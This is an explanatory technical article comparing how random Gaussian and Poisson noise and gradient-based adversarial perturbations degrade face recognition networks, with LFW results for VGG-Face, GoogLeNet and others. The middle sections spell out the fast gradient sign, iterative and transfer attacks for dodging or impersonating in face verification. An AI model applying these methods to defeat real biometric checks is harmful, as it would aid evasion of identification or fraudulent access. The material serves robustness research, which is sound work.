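# Random Image Noise in Face Recognition: How Gaussian and Poisson Noise Lower Accuracy, Compared with Adversarial Perturbations

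## How face recognition decides, and what random and adversarial noise are

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to identify the people in them. Payment services, automated border gates and building-entry systems use it. Most current systems use a deep neural network, a program with millions of numbers set by training on labelled photographs. These networks make few mistakes on clean photographs. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of face networks on degraded images, lists 19 networks with accuracies between 98.2% and 99.8% on a standard test.

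Two kinds of change to the image lower those figures. Random noise is the grain that a camera produces, mostly in poor light. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes to make the network err, and it can succeed at sizes where random noise has little effect.

### From photograph to decision

Suppose a border gate compares a traveller's live photograph with the picture in the passport. A detector first finds the face in the frame. An alignment step then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a library for testing face networks against adversarial perturbations, uses a program called MTCNN for both steps and resizes every face to 112 × 112 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the network receives 37,632 numbers.

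The network, written f, turns those numbers into a much shorter list, the embedding. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used training method in which the embedding has 512 numbers. During training, the network has to assign each photograph to the right person from a large set. ArcFace deliberately makes this harder by adding a fixed angle to the angle between an embedding and the centre of the correct person's embeddings, so the network scores well only if it places one person's images close together and different people's images well apart. The people at the border gate need not have been in the training set.

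The system then compares the two embeddings by their cosine similarity,

s(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁)·f(x₂) / (‖f(x₁)‖ ‖f(x₂)‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If s reaches a threshold T, the output is "same person"; otherwise it is "different people". Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*, use exactly this rule. Yang and colleagues use the squared distance between embeddings of unit length instead, which comes to the same thing, because that distance equals 2 − 2s.

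Their match thresholds for 15 networks run from 1.083 to 1.683 in squared distance, which converts to cosine similarities between 0.46 and 0.16. The public ArcFace network has a threshold of 1.432, or a cosine similarity of 0.28 (an angle of about 73.5 degrees), so two photographs of one person can have rather different embeddings and still match. At that threshold, a genuine pair (two images of the same person) that scores 0.70 on the clean images can lose about 0.42 before the decision changes, while a pair that scores 0.30 can lose only about 0.02. Because pairs start at different distances from the threshold, accuracy tends to fall gradually as noise increases.

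Noise can also keep the detector from finding a face, in which case no embedding is computed. Kang and colleagues aligned their photographs before adding noise, so their figures for open networks don't include this failure.

The border gate performs verification, which means confirming one claimed identity. In identification, the system compares a new embedding with that of every enrolled person and returns the closest match. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of these searches that return the right person. With 1,000 people enrolled, guessing gives a rank-1 accuracy of 0.1%. Noise can make a search fail even when the genuine pair still scores above the verification threshold, because only one other enrolled person has to score higher.

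### The LFW pair test

Much of the evidence on noise comes from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, 1,680 of whom appear more than once. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues collected the images from news articles on the web, and they note in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* that few were taken in very low light. Researchers who want noisy faces therefore usually add the noise with software, which also lets them know exactly how much they added.

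The standard test has 6,000 pairs in ten sets. According to the database's *lfw readme* file, each set holds 300 genuine pairs and 300 impostor pairs (images of two different people). The experimenter chooses the threshold on nine sets, measures accuracy on the tenth, repeats this until each set has been used once for testing, and reports the mean. One pair counts for about 0.017 percentage points, so a score of 99.83% means ten errors.

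Because half the pairs are genuine, random guessing gets 50% right on average. A system that always answers "different people" also scores 50%, and noise is more likely to lower accuracy to 50% this way in practice. Once noise has pushed all similarities below a fixed threshold, the system rejects every pair, which is wrong for the genuine pairs and right for the impostor pairs. An accuracy of 75% is only halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

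The measured effect of noise also depends on how the threshold is set. If noise lowers all similarity scores by the same amount, an experimenter who chooses a new threshold on the noisy pairs will measure no loss of accuracy, but a gate with a threshold fixed on clean images would start to reject people it should admit.

The original LFW report called this task "pair matching" and used "verification" for comparisons with a gallery of known people. Huang and Learned-Miller (2014) switched to "face verification" for the pair test in an update also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, and most later work uses their term.

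### Gaussian and Poisson noise

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many benchmarks divide by 255 first, so that black is 0 and white is 1. On that scale Gaussian noise is

x' = x + η, with η drawn from N(0, σ²),

where x is the clean value, x' the noisy one, and η a fresh random number for every value in the image. The standard deviation σ sets the strength. About two thirds of the draws fall within one σ of zero, and the spread is the same for dark and bright pixels.

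*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) attributes Gaussian noise to the sensor electronics, including the amplifier, that read out the charge each pixel has collected. The noise is most visible in dim scenes, where the camera amplifies it along with the weak signal. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) also associates it with low light. Kang and colleagues applied that paper's noise types and five-level scale to faces.

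Poisson noise, which benchmarks call shot noise, has its origin in the light itself. Light arrives as separate particles, photons, and the number that lands on a pixel fluctuates even when the scene does not change. If the average count is N, the variance is also N and the standard deviation is √N. Benchmarks imitate this with

x' = Poisson(c·x)/c.

Here c·x plays the part of the average photon count. The average of x' is still x, and its variance is x/c, so a smaller c means fewer photons and stronger noise. With c = 60, the mildest setting that Kang and colleagues use, three pixels fare as follows:

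| Clean value x | Average count | Standard deviation of the count | Standard deviation of x' | As a share of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (dark) | 3 | 1.7 | 0.029 | 58% |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 30 | 5.5 | 0.091 | 18% |
| 0.9 (bright) | 54 | 7.3 | 0.122 | 14% |

The bright pixel has the most noise in absolute terms, but the dark pixel has far more noise relative to its brightness. A shaded cheek therefore loses more of its detail than a lit forehead.

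Studies differ in which scale they use for σ, and the conversion is a division by 255. A σ of 20 on the 0–255 scale is 0.078 on the 0–1 scale. The five severity levels of Kang and colleagues look like this in both units, with the Poisson setting of the same level alongside:

| Severity | σ, 0–1 scale | σ, 0–255 scale | Photon scale c | Poisson standard deviation at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
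| 1 | 0.08 | 20.4 | 60 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 30.6 | 25 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 45.9 | 12 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66.3 | 5 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 96.9 | 3 | 0.408 |

At every severity level, Poisson noise is slightly stronger than Gaussian noise on a mid-grey pixel but weaker on dark ones. The two are equally strong at a brightness of roughly 0.4. A network that does worse on Poisson noise than on Gaussian noise at severity 3 may do so partly because it received more noise.

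Grm and colleagues raised σ from 20 to 200 in steps of 20, on the 0–255 scale. Their σ of 20 matches severity 1 in the table, their σ of 100 is close to severity 5, and their σ of 200 is about twice that. Severity numbers alone are not safe to compare across studies, because the settings can depend on image size. In the YAMLE software library's version of the benchmark code, severity 5 means a σ of 0.38 for images of 65 pixels or more and only 0.10 for images of 32 pixels or fewer.

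After adding noise, the software clips each value to the valid range, so anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. At σ = 0.08, clipping almost never affects a mid-grey pixel. At σ = 0.38, it turns about 19% of mid-grey pixels pure black or pure white, and at the σ of 200 in Grm and colleagues' last step, it does this to more than half. Clipping also shifts the average brightness of pixels near the ends of the range. At σ = 0.38, a white pixel darkens by about 0.15 on average, and a black pixel brightens by the same amount. Strong Gaussian noise therefore reduces a face's contrast as well as adding grain, and the change that reaches the network is smaller than the nominal σ suggests.

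Poisson noise needs clipping only at the top of the range, since a count cannot be negative. At c = 3, each colour value can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and about 22% of mid-grey values drop to zero.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation δ also gives a new image x + δ, but an attacker chooses δ to change the network's output. If δ could be any size, the attacker could simply paste in another face, so researchers set a limit ε on its size.

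Researchers measure the size of a change to an image in two main ways, and how noise compares with an adversarial perturbation depends on which they use. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), where each δ is the change to one value in the image. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A perturbation that moves each of the 37,632 values of a 112 × 112 face image by 8 on the 0–255 scale has an L∞ norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 6.1 on the 0–1 scale. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 has an L2 norm of about 15.5 before clipping, roughly two and a half times as much. Its L∞ norm is usually above 0.32, more than ten times as much, because a few of so many random draws are very large.

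Attacks on face verification aim at either dodging or impersonation. In dodging, the attacker tries to push the similarity of a genuine pair below the threshold, for instance to avoid recognition by a surveillance camera. In impersonation, the attacker tries to raise the similarity of an impostor pair above the threshold.

Both use the gradient of the similarity. Write r for the reference photograph and s(x, r) for its cosine similarity to the image x that the attacker controls. The gradient ∇ₓs(x, r) lists, for each of the 37,632 input values, how fast the similarity would change if that value rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method takes one step:

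x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x, r)) for dodging,

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x, r)) for impersonation.

Only the sign of each gradient entry counts, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε in the direction that helps the attacker. Random noise of equal size moves some values in directions that help the attacker and others in directions that don't, so most of its effects cancel. For an L2 budget, the attacker replaces the sign with the gradient divided by its length. Yang and colleagues write the formulas in terms of squared distance, which rises as similarity falls, so their plus and minus signs are reversed.

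A gradient is accurate only close to the point where the attacker computed it, and one large step can overshoot. The iterated form takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x_{t+1} = clip_{x,ε}( x_t − α · sign(∇ₓ s(x_t, r)) ),

again with a plus sign for impersonation. Here the clipping has a second job. It pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image. With ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, a value that starts at 120 can wander in steps of two but never leaves the range from 112 to 128. The literature knows this procedure as the basic iterative method and, in a closely related version, as projected gradient descent. Yang and colleagues ran only the former because the two perform about equally well.

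Studies report results for random noise and for attacks in different units. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average-case performance, on corruptions chosen without reference to the network, from worst-case performance, on small changes made for that network. On the balanced LFW test, random noise that destroys all information leaves an accuracy of 50%. An attack can push accuracy lower because it can turn right answers into wrong ones on both genuine and impostor pairs. Studies of attacks usually report a success rate, the share of attacked pairs on which the system gives the wrong answer, and this can reach 100%. Yang and colleagues also search for the smallest ε at which the attack works on each pair, and report the median.

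All these formulas use the gradient, so the attacker needs the network's architecture and parameters to compute them. An attack with that access is called a white-box attack. An outsider attacking a commercial service lacks that access, but can compute the perturbation on a substitute network and submit the image in the hope that it also causes an error in the target network. This is a transfer attack, and it depends on the two networks having similar weaknesses. Some methods aim to make transfer more likely, such as the momentum iterative method, which carries over part of the earlier gradients at each step to make the perturbation less specific to the substitute. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a network is safe, since the network may still fail against an attacker who has its gradients.

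## Why random noise does less than an optimised perturbation of the same size

For small changes to an image, the similarity score depends almost entirely on how far the image moves in one direction. An attacker puts the whole change into that direction. Random noise of the same size is spread over the tens of thousands of directions in which a face image can change, so very little of it falls in the one that affects the score.

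### The linear case

Take a genuine pair, a photograph x and a reference photograph r, and change only x. For a small change δ, the similarity is close to a linear function of the pixel values:

s(x + δ, r) ≈ s(x, r) + g·δ.

Here g is the gradient ∇ₓs(x, r) from the attack formulas, and g·δ is the sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … over all values in the image.

If δ is Gaussian noise η, each term gᵢηᵢ is a normal random number with mean zero and variance σ²gᵢ². The terms are independent, so their variances add, and the total change in the score has mean zero, variance σ²(g₁² + g₂² + …) and standard deviation σ‖g‖₂.

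If an attacker instead shifts every value by ε against the sign of its gradient entry, each term contributes −ε|gᵢ| and the terms don't cancel. The score falls by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. No other change with an L∞ norm of ε lowers a linear score further. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that the smallest L∞ change that reaches a linear decision boundary is the margin divided by ‖g‖₁.

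A 112 × 112 colour image has d = 37,632 values. When σ = ε, the noise and the sign perturbation have almost the same L2 length, ε√d, and how much more the attack achieves depends on the ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. If the gradient entries are roughly normal with standard deviation τ, their average absolute value is √(2/π)·τ, or about 0.80τ. Then ‖g‖₁ is about 0.80·d·τ and ‖g‖₂ is about √d·τ, so the ratio is about 0.80√d. Since √d is about 194, the optimised perturbation moves the score by about 155 times the standard deviation of the change that noise causes.

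The normal distribution is an assumption, but Franceschi and colleagues obtain the same factor of √(2/π) for any gradient whose direction is random. If only a tenth of the gradient's entries were nonzero, perhaps because the network relied mostly on the eyes, the ratio would drop to about 49. If the perturbation's L2 norm is limited instead, the attacker follows the gradient itself and gains the full factor of 194, however the gradient's entries are distributed.

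The genuine pair described earlier can lose 0.42 in similarity before it reaches the ArcFace threshold. If a sign perturbation with ε = 1 on the 0–255 scale were just enough to cause that loss, noise with σ = 1 would give the score a standard deviation of 0.42/155, or 0.0027. At σ = 20.4, the mildest setting of Kang and colleagues, the standard deviation would be 0.055, and the decision would change only if a draw fell at least 7.6 standard deviations below the mean.

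### Distance to the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of images whose similarity to r is exactly T. Let D be the L2 distance from x to the nearest of them. In the linear case

D = (s(x, r) − T)/‖g‖₂,

and noise changes the decision with probability

P(error) = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. An error rate of 1% requires D/σ = 2.33, hence σ = 0.43D. Noise of that strength has an L2 length of 0.43D × 194, or about 83D. An attacker gets an error every time with a length just over D.

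| Error rate under noise | σ needed | L2 length of the noise at d = 37,632 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.32D | 63D |
| 1% | 0.43D | 83D |
| 10% | 0.78D | 151D |
| 25% | 1.48D | 288D |
| 40% | 3.95D | 766D |

In the example, D is 0.61 on the 0–1 scale. The error rate reaches 1% at σ = 0.26, which is also severity 4 in Kang and colleagues. At that σ, the noise has a length of about 50.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) illustrates the same reasoning with a linear classifier that has 2,500 inputs. Random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to cause a 1% error rate. The formula above gives a ratio of about 21 for this case.

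*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) extends the formula to classifiers with many classes, where noise can cross any of several boundaries. The simple version is enough for verification, which has one boundary, but in identification every other enrolled person adds a boundary.

### Curved boundaries

Neural networks are not linear, so their decision boundaries can curve. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much a boundary can curve before the √d factor no longer holds. They pick a random direction and ask how far one has to move along it, forwards or backwards, before the decision changes. They prove that if the boundary is flat enough, this distance is on the order of √d·D with high probability, where d is the number of input dimensions and D is the distance to the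 nearest point on the boundary.

They also treat a mixture of chance and optimisation, which they call semi-random noise. Someone picks m random directions, and the attacker may combine those m in the best possible way but may use no others. The length needed is then about

√(d/m)·D.

When m = d, the attacker can choose any perturbation and needs only length D. When m = 1, there is nothing left to optimise, and the length needed for a face image is on the order of 194D. This drops to about 61D with m = 10 and roughly 10D with m = 376, which is about 1% of all dimensions. A perturbation can therefore be almost entirely random and still be far more effective than noise.

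To measure bending, they fit balls against the boundary from both sides at every point and take R, the radius of the largest ball that still fits at the worst point. The curvature is κ = 1/R, which is zero for a flat boundary. The theorem requires

κ·D ≤ (0.2/ζ)·(m/d),

where ζ is a constant that depends on m and on how certain the result should be. For bounds that hold with at least 80% probability, and m = 376, this works out to an R of at least about 600D. For m = 1, ζ grows to more than 1,000 and R has to exceed 200 million D. The bounds are also loose at m = 1. Even for a perfectly flat boundary, they allow any length from about 60D to 6,400D, because some random lines run nearly parallel to the boundary. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that violates it may still follow the rule.

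Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. At m = d/100, the smallest value they tested, the perturbations needed to change the networks' classifications were on average 4% to 10% longer than √(d/m)·D. They also estimated the boundaries' curvature from two-dimensional slices and found it small enough for the theorem to apply down to about m = d/1000, which is 38 dimensions for a face image. They did not check the rule numerically for pure noise, where m = 1.

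Franceschi and colleagues later tested pure noise on VGG-19, a network that sorts photographs into object classes, using 200 photographs from the ImageNet collection. For each photograph, they found the noise size at which 1.5% of noisy copies received a different label, and compared it with a prediction based on the distance to the boundary. The prediction was accurate for several shapes of noise, from noise concentrated in few pixels to noise spread evenly. Its one fitted constant came from a different problem, a linear classifier of handwritten digits. They also predicted how coarsely one can round the pixel values before the label changes, and found that most photographs kept their label with only three bits, or eight levels, of colour information. These tests all used object and digit classifiers, so applying the √d rule to face networks remains an extrapolation. The argument for the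 rule requires a boundary that is nearly flat around the image, but it doesn't depend on what the image shows.

### Inferring the distance from errors under noise

One can also run the formula backwards. Counting errors on noisy copies of an image is easy, whereas finding the true nearest error is practically impossible for a large network. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, therefore solve for the distance:

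D = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where μ is the error rate at noise level σ and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A linear model that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 must have an error at a distance of 0.23. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 values each, noise at that level has a length of 5.54, about 24 times the distance. In a 112 × 112 face image the noise would have a length of 19.4 and the nearest error would still lie at 0.23.

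Ford and colleagues then tested real networks. For each test image, they searched for the σ that gave a 1% error rate and used projected gradient descent, the iterated attack, to find an error as close to the image as possible. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell near the line that the formula predicts. The network that deviated most had been adversarially trained, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted. The attack can miss closer errors, so all these distances are upper limits on the true ones.

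They conclude that adversarial perturbations need no separate explanation. If a network's boundary is roughly flat and it makes occasional mistakes under large random noise, it should also make mistakes very close to the clean image. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph at σ = 0.08 were labelled "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at the poodle label found one at 0.189, but an attack free to choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024. A distance estimated from the noise rate for one wrong label can therefore be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind. A verification system has only two possible outputs, so it avoids this problem.

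Part of their argument does not assume a flat boundary, because the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about normal distributions, applies to an error region of any shape. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Among shapes with the same error rate, a flat boundary leaves the errors farthest from the typical noisy image. The theorem limits this distance for noisy images but not for the clean photograph, where attacks on face systems usually start.

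The flat-boundary approximation can also fail completely. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but was no better under noise. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task where they knew the correct boundary. Ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, on images that people also find hard, while adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. High accuracy on clean photographs therefore can't be used to estimate D, which has to be inferred from errors under noise.

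### Poisson noise

With Poisson noise, each pixel value has its own variance, xᵢ/c. The change in a linear score still has mean zero, and its variance is

(g₁²x₁ + g₂²x₂ + …)/c.

To first order, the variance of the score change under Poisson noise is b·‖g‖₂²/c, where b is the average brightness of the image with each pixel value weighted by its squared gradient entry. Poisson noise therefore affects the score like Gaussian noise with σ = √(b/c). At c = 60, the effective σ is 0.091 if the network relies on mid-grey areas (b = 0.5), 0.058 if it relies on dark ones (b = 0.2) and 0.115 if it relies on bright ones (b = 0.8). Poisson noise can therefore be milder or harsher than Gaussian noise at the same severity setting, depending on which parts of the face the network relies on.

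The error formula still applies to photon counts, although they are not normally distributed, because the score adds up thousands of independent contributions and, by the central limit theorem, such a sum is close to normal. Han and colleagues prove this for independent noise in high dimensions, provided that no small group of contributions dominates the total. Even at c = 3, where each colour value has only four possible levels, the sum over a whole face can be nearly normal. A network that relied on a handful of pixels would be an exception.

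The advantage of an optimised L2 perturbation also depends on whether the gradient is stronger in dark or bright areas. The perturbation's effect is √(d·x̄/b) times the standard deviation produced by Poisson noise of the same length, where x̄ is the ordinary average brightness. If the gradient is equally strong in dark and bright areas, b equals x̄ and the factor is again 194. With x̄ = 0.5, the factor would be 307 for a network that relies on dark areas (b = 0.2) and 153 for one that relies on bright areas (b = 0.8).

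Franceschi and colleagues tested a related case on VGG-19 with 30,000 ImageNet photographs. They added Gaussian noise whose variance followed brightness, but only to pixels above a brightness threshold. They predicted that a 15% error rate would require a noise length between ½√d·D and 2√d·D. Most measurements fell in or near that range, though those for images with many white pixels sometimes exceeded it. They suggest that the network's gradient at white pixels may not be typical of the whole image, because these pixels often belong to the background.

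### Why average similarity falls

The linear model makes two predictions that cannot be right for strong noise. It predicts that the error rate for a correctly decided pair never exceeds 50%, since Φ(−D/σ) only approaches one half as σ grows. It also predicts that noise leaves the average similarity unchanged, but in experiments the average for genuine pairs falls steadily as noise increases.

The next term of the approximation supplies a fall. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the similarity with respect to the pixel values. The extra term is ½ηᵀHη, a sum of products ηᵢηⱼ weighted by the entries of H. For two different values the product averages zero, because the noise values are independent. For a value paired with itself, it averages σ². Only the diagonal of H is left:

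E[s(x + η, r)] ≈ s(x, r) + ½σ²·tr(H),

where E denotes the average over noise and tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The result is an old one for training losses. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) credits the approach to Bishop (1995), and *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) contains the formula for an arbitrary loss function. Applying it to the cosine similarity of faces is an inference, but the algebra only needs a function with second derivatives.

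The sign of tr(H) also has to be inferred. Compare a noisy photograph with its own clean version. The similarity starts at 1, its maximum, and can only fall. If J is the matrix of first derivatives of the embedding after scaling to unit length, the average fall is ½σ²‖J‖²_F, where ‖J‖²_F is the sum of all squared entries of J. For a different photograph r of the same person, the trace is

tr(H) = −s(x, r)·‖J‖²_F + remainder.

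The remainder comes from the curvature of the embedding itself and can be positive or negative. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) uses the Gauss–Newton approximation to drop a comparable term from its analysis of training losses. If the remainder averages to zero over many pairs, noise lowers every similarity by the same proportion. Genuine pairs would then lose much more similarity than impostor pairs, which often start near zero.

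A trace of −6 would considerably change the earlier example. Both this value and the strength of the attack are invented for illustration. With the shift, the error rate is Φ(−(0.42 + shift)/spread).

| σ (severity) | Random spread of the score | Average shift | Error rate, linear | Error rate with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (1) | 0.055 | −0.019 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 0.12 (2) | 0.083 | −0.043 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
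| 0.18 (3) | 0.125 | −0.097 | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| 0.26 (4) | 0.180 | −0.203 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 0.38 (5) | 0.263 | −0.433 | 5.5% | 52% |

The spread grows in proportion to σ and the shift in proportion to σ², so the shift matters little when σ is small but dominates when σ is large. At the last step the error rate exceeds 50%, which is impossible under the linear model.

Such a shift is compatible with the nearly flat boundaries that both Fawzi et al. and Ford et al. found. A trace of −6 spread evenly over 37,632 values gives each a second derivative of only −0.00016. The attack in the example has an L2 length of 0.76, so this curvature changes its score by only about 0.00005. Severity 5 noise is 97 times as long, and the effect of curvature grows with the square of the length, so even a slight curvature matters for strong noise.

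Evenly spread curvature also makes the shift almost the same for every noise sample. The squared length of Gaussian noise in 37,632 dimensions varies by only about 0.7%, and Han and colleagues observe that such a quadratic term acts like a constant in high dimensions.

The formula fails in some respects for real networks, many of which use ReLU units. These units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so an embedding built from them consists of flat pieces and its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, although scaling it to unit length still gives the cosine similarity some curvature. Noise nevertheless shifts the average output of a ReLU unit. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem, 2019) uses an exact formula for a network with one hidden layer. When a unit's clean input is exactly zero and the noise reaching it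 has standard deviation σ, its average output rises from zero to 0.40σ. Second derivatives at the clean image do not capture this shift, which is proportional to σ rather than σ². For a ReLU network, tr(H) is better understood as an average curvature over the region that the noise covers.

Clipping also shifts the average score. When noise is strong, clipping leaves white pixels darker and black pixels brighter on average, so the average change to the image is no longer zero and even a linear score shifts. Curvature, ReLU units and clipping could each contribute to the measured fall in similarity, but how much each contributes cannot be determined from the fall alone.

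All of these approximations get worse as noise increases. Han and colleagues compared their linear estimate with direct counts over 10,000 noisy copies per image on a CIFAR-10 network, and found that the estimate's error grew with σ. The estimate stayed accurate over a wider range of σ for networks whose training had made them less sensitive to noise.

Direct measurement avoids the problem. Levene and Harris (June 2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, treat the network as a black box. They add Gaussian noise many times at each σ and report the 95th percentile of the network's mean squared error. As σ increases, this value stays nearly flat, then climbs steeply and levels off. They attribute the flat start to a region where the network is locally linear. The linear model also produces a flat start, but for the simpler reason that errors are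 negligible until σ reaches about a third of D.

Their five data sets include no faces, and the largest inputs are handwritten digits with 784 values. They did not compare noise with adversarial perturbations, so the √d factor remains untested. They did vary the probability of adding noise to each value (25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), which allows a rough check of the approximations. In both the linear and the second-order model, noise on a quarter of the values should need twice the σ to do the same damage. For the digits, the error doubled at σ = 0.15 with noise on every value and at σ = 0.46 with noise on a quarter of them, about three times as much. These figures come from fitted curves, but the gap is large enough to suggest that neither model predicts the effect of strong noise precisely, even on a small network.

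## Experiments that raise the noise level step by step

Neither the linear nor the second-order model is reliable for strong noise, so researchers repeat the same recognition test at increasing values of σ and plot the accuracy. Two early studies did this with networks that are no longer in use, but their curves still show how accuracy falls as noise increases. A later experiment repeated the test on an ArcFace-type network.

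### Searching for a noisy face

In *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?* (2016), Karahan, Kılınç Yıldırım and colleagues tested three convolutional networks, which analyse an image by passing small learned filters over it. They retrained AlexNet and GoogLeNet, originally object classifiers, on about 530,000 photographs of 10,770 people, and used VGG-Face as released.

The task was identification on LFW. The system had 4,249 people enrolled with one photograph each and ran 3,143 searches, all for people who were enrolled. Karahan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the search photograph only, with σ from 10 to 50 in steps of 10 on the 0–255 scale. They also published the cosine similarity between one noisy face and a clean photograph of the same person:

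| Network | Rank-1, clean | σ = 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 70.13% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| AlexNet | 51.76% | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| GoogLeNet | 77.12% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

At the strongest noise, rank-1 accuracy fell below 6% for all three networks. Guessing would succeed in about 0.02% of searches, so some information about identity may have survived. For comparison, covering the region around the eyes reduced accuracy to between 3.0% and 6.8%. GoogLeNet was the most accurate network on clean photographs, but it and AlexNet lost accuracy faster than VGG-Face as the noise grew.

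For VGG-Face, the similarity of the example face drops by 0.05 at σ = 10, by 0.17 at σ = 20 and by 0.36 at σ = 30. The second-order model predicts a drop proportional to σ², which would give 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45. The decline then slows as the similarity approaches values typical of unrelated faces. GoogLeNet fits the prediction less well, with a loss of 0.01 followed by 0.21. A single face is not enough to establish whether the prediction holds for either network.

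The strength of the noise in this experiment is uncertain. Karahan and colleagues write that they "normalized" the result to the range from 0 to 255, which could mean clipping or linear rescaling. If the noisy values at σ = 50 ran from −150 to 405, rescaling would reduce both the noise and the face's contrast to 46% of their original size. The noise would be just as strong relative to the face, but it would reach the network with a σ of about 23. Their σ of 50 may therefore not be comparable to a σ of 50 in a study that clips.

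### Four networks with the same training

The networks in that comparison had been trained on different photographs, so VGG-Face's greater resistance could have come from its training data. Grm and colleagues removed this difference by training AlexNet, VGG-Face, GoogLeNet and the much smaller SqueezeNet from scratch on the same set of about 1.8 million photographs of 2,622 people. They then ran the LFW pair test with noise added to one image of each pair, raising σ from 20 to 200 and clipping the resulting pixel values.

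VGG-Face was again the most robust. AlexNet and SqueezeNet came next, with nearly equal results, and GoogLeNet lost the most accuracy. The accuracies appear only in a graph, so the ranking is more reliable than any single value.

The number of parameters does not explain the ranking, because AlexNet has about 15 times as many as SqueezeNet and did no better. Depth does not explain it either. GoogLeNet had 37 layers in this study and AlexNet had seven. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) had suggested that deeper networks have more room to learn features that noise does not disturb. In its tests on 10,000 photographs of objects, GoogLeNet and the 16-layer VGG-16 lost accuracy more slowly than two shallower networks. The two studies used different tasks and different versions of GoogLeNet, and only the VGG design did well in both.

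Dodge and Karam also examined the outputs of VGG-16's layers. Noise activated many filters in the first layer, which respond to fine detail, and the effect continued through to the last layer. Blur hardly changed the first layer's output but still altered the last layer's considerably.

At σ = 200, clipping removes roughly half the contrast around mid-grey, which could account for part of the drop in accuracy that Grm and colleagues measured. In a separate test, however, they removed more than 60% of the contrast without adding noise, and accuracy stayed well above 90%. The grain therefore probably caused most of the drop.

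VGG-Face resisted noise, but it fell behind GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet when the researchers blanked out the nose or the area around the eyes.

### Why accuracy holds, drops and levels off

Similarity scores start to fall as soon as noise is added, but a decision changes only when a score crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, the VGG-Face and GoogLeNet scores in the table would count as a match up to σ = 30 and as a mismatch from σ = 40. The AlexNet score would already count as a mismatch at σ = 20.

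A simple calculation extends this to many pairs. Suppose that the similarities of genuine pairs are normally distributed around 0.60 on clean photographs, that those of impostor pairs are distributed around 0, and that both have a standard deviation of 0.10. Noise lowers the genuine average and changes nothing else. These numbers are invented, but they give curves of the right general shape:

| Average genuine similarity | Verification, threshold fixed at 0.30 | Verification, best threshold at each step | Rank-1 among 4,249 people |
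|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (clean) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 90% |
| 0.40 | 92.0% | 97.7% | 64% |
| 0.30 | 74.9% | 93.3% | 27% |
| 0.20 | 57.9% | 84.1% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 51.1% | 69.1% | 0.6% |

In the fixed-threshold column, the first 0.10 drop in similarity lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, because few genuine pairs were close to the threshold. The third lowers it by 17 points, because the middle of the distribution of genuine pairs is now crossing the threshold. After that, few genuine pairs remain above the threshold, and accuracy settles near 50%. If the average similarity falls with σ², the flat start would be even longer on a plot of accuracy against σ.

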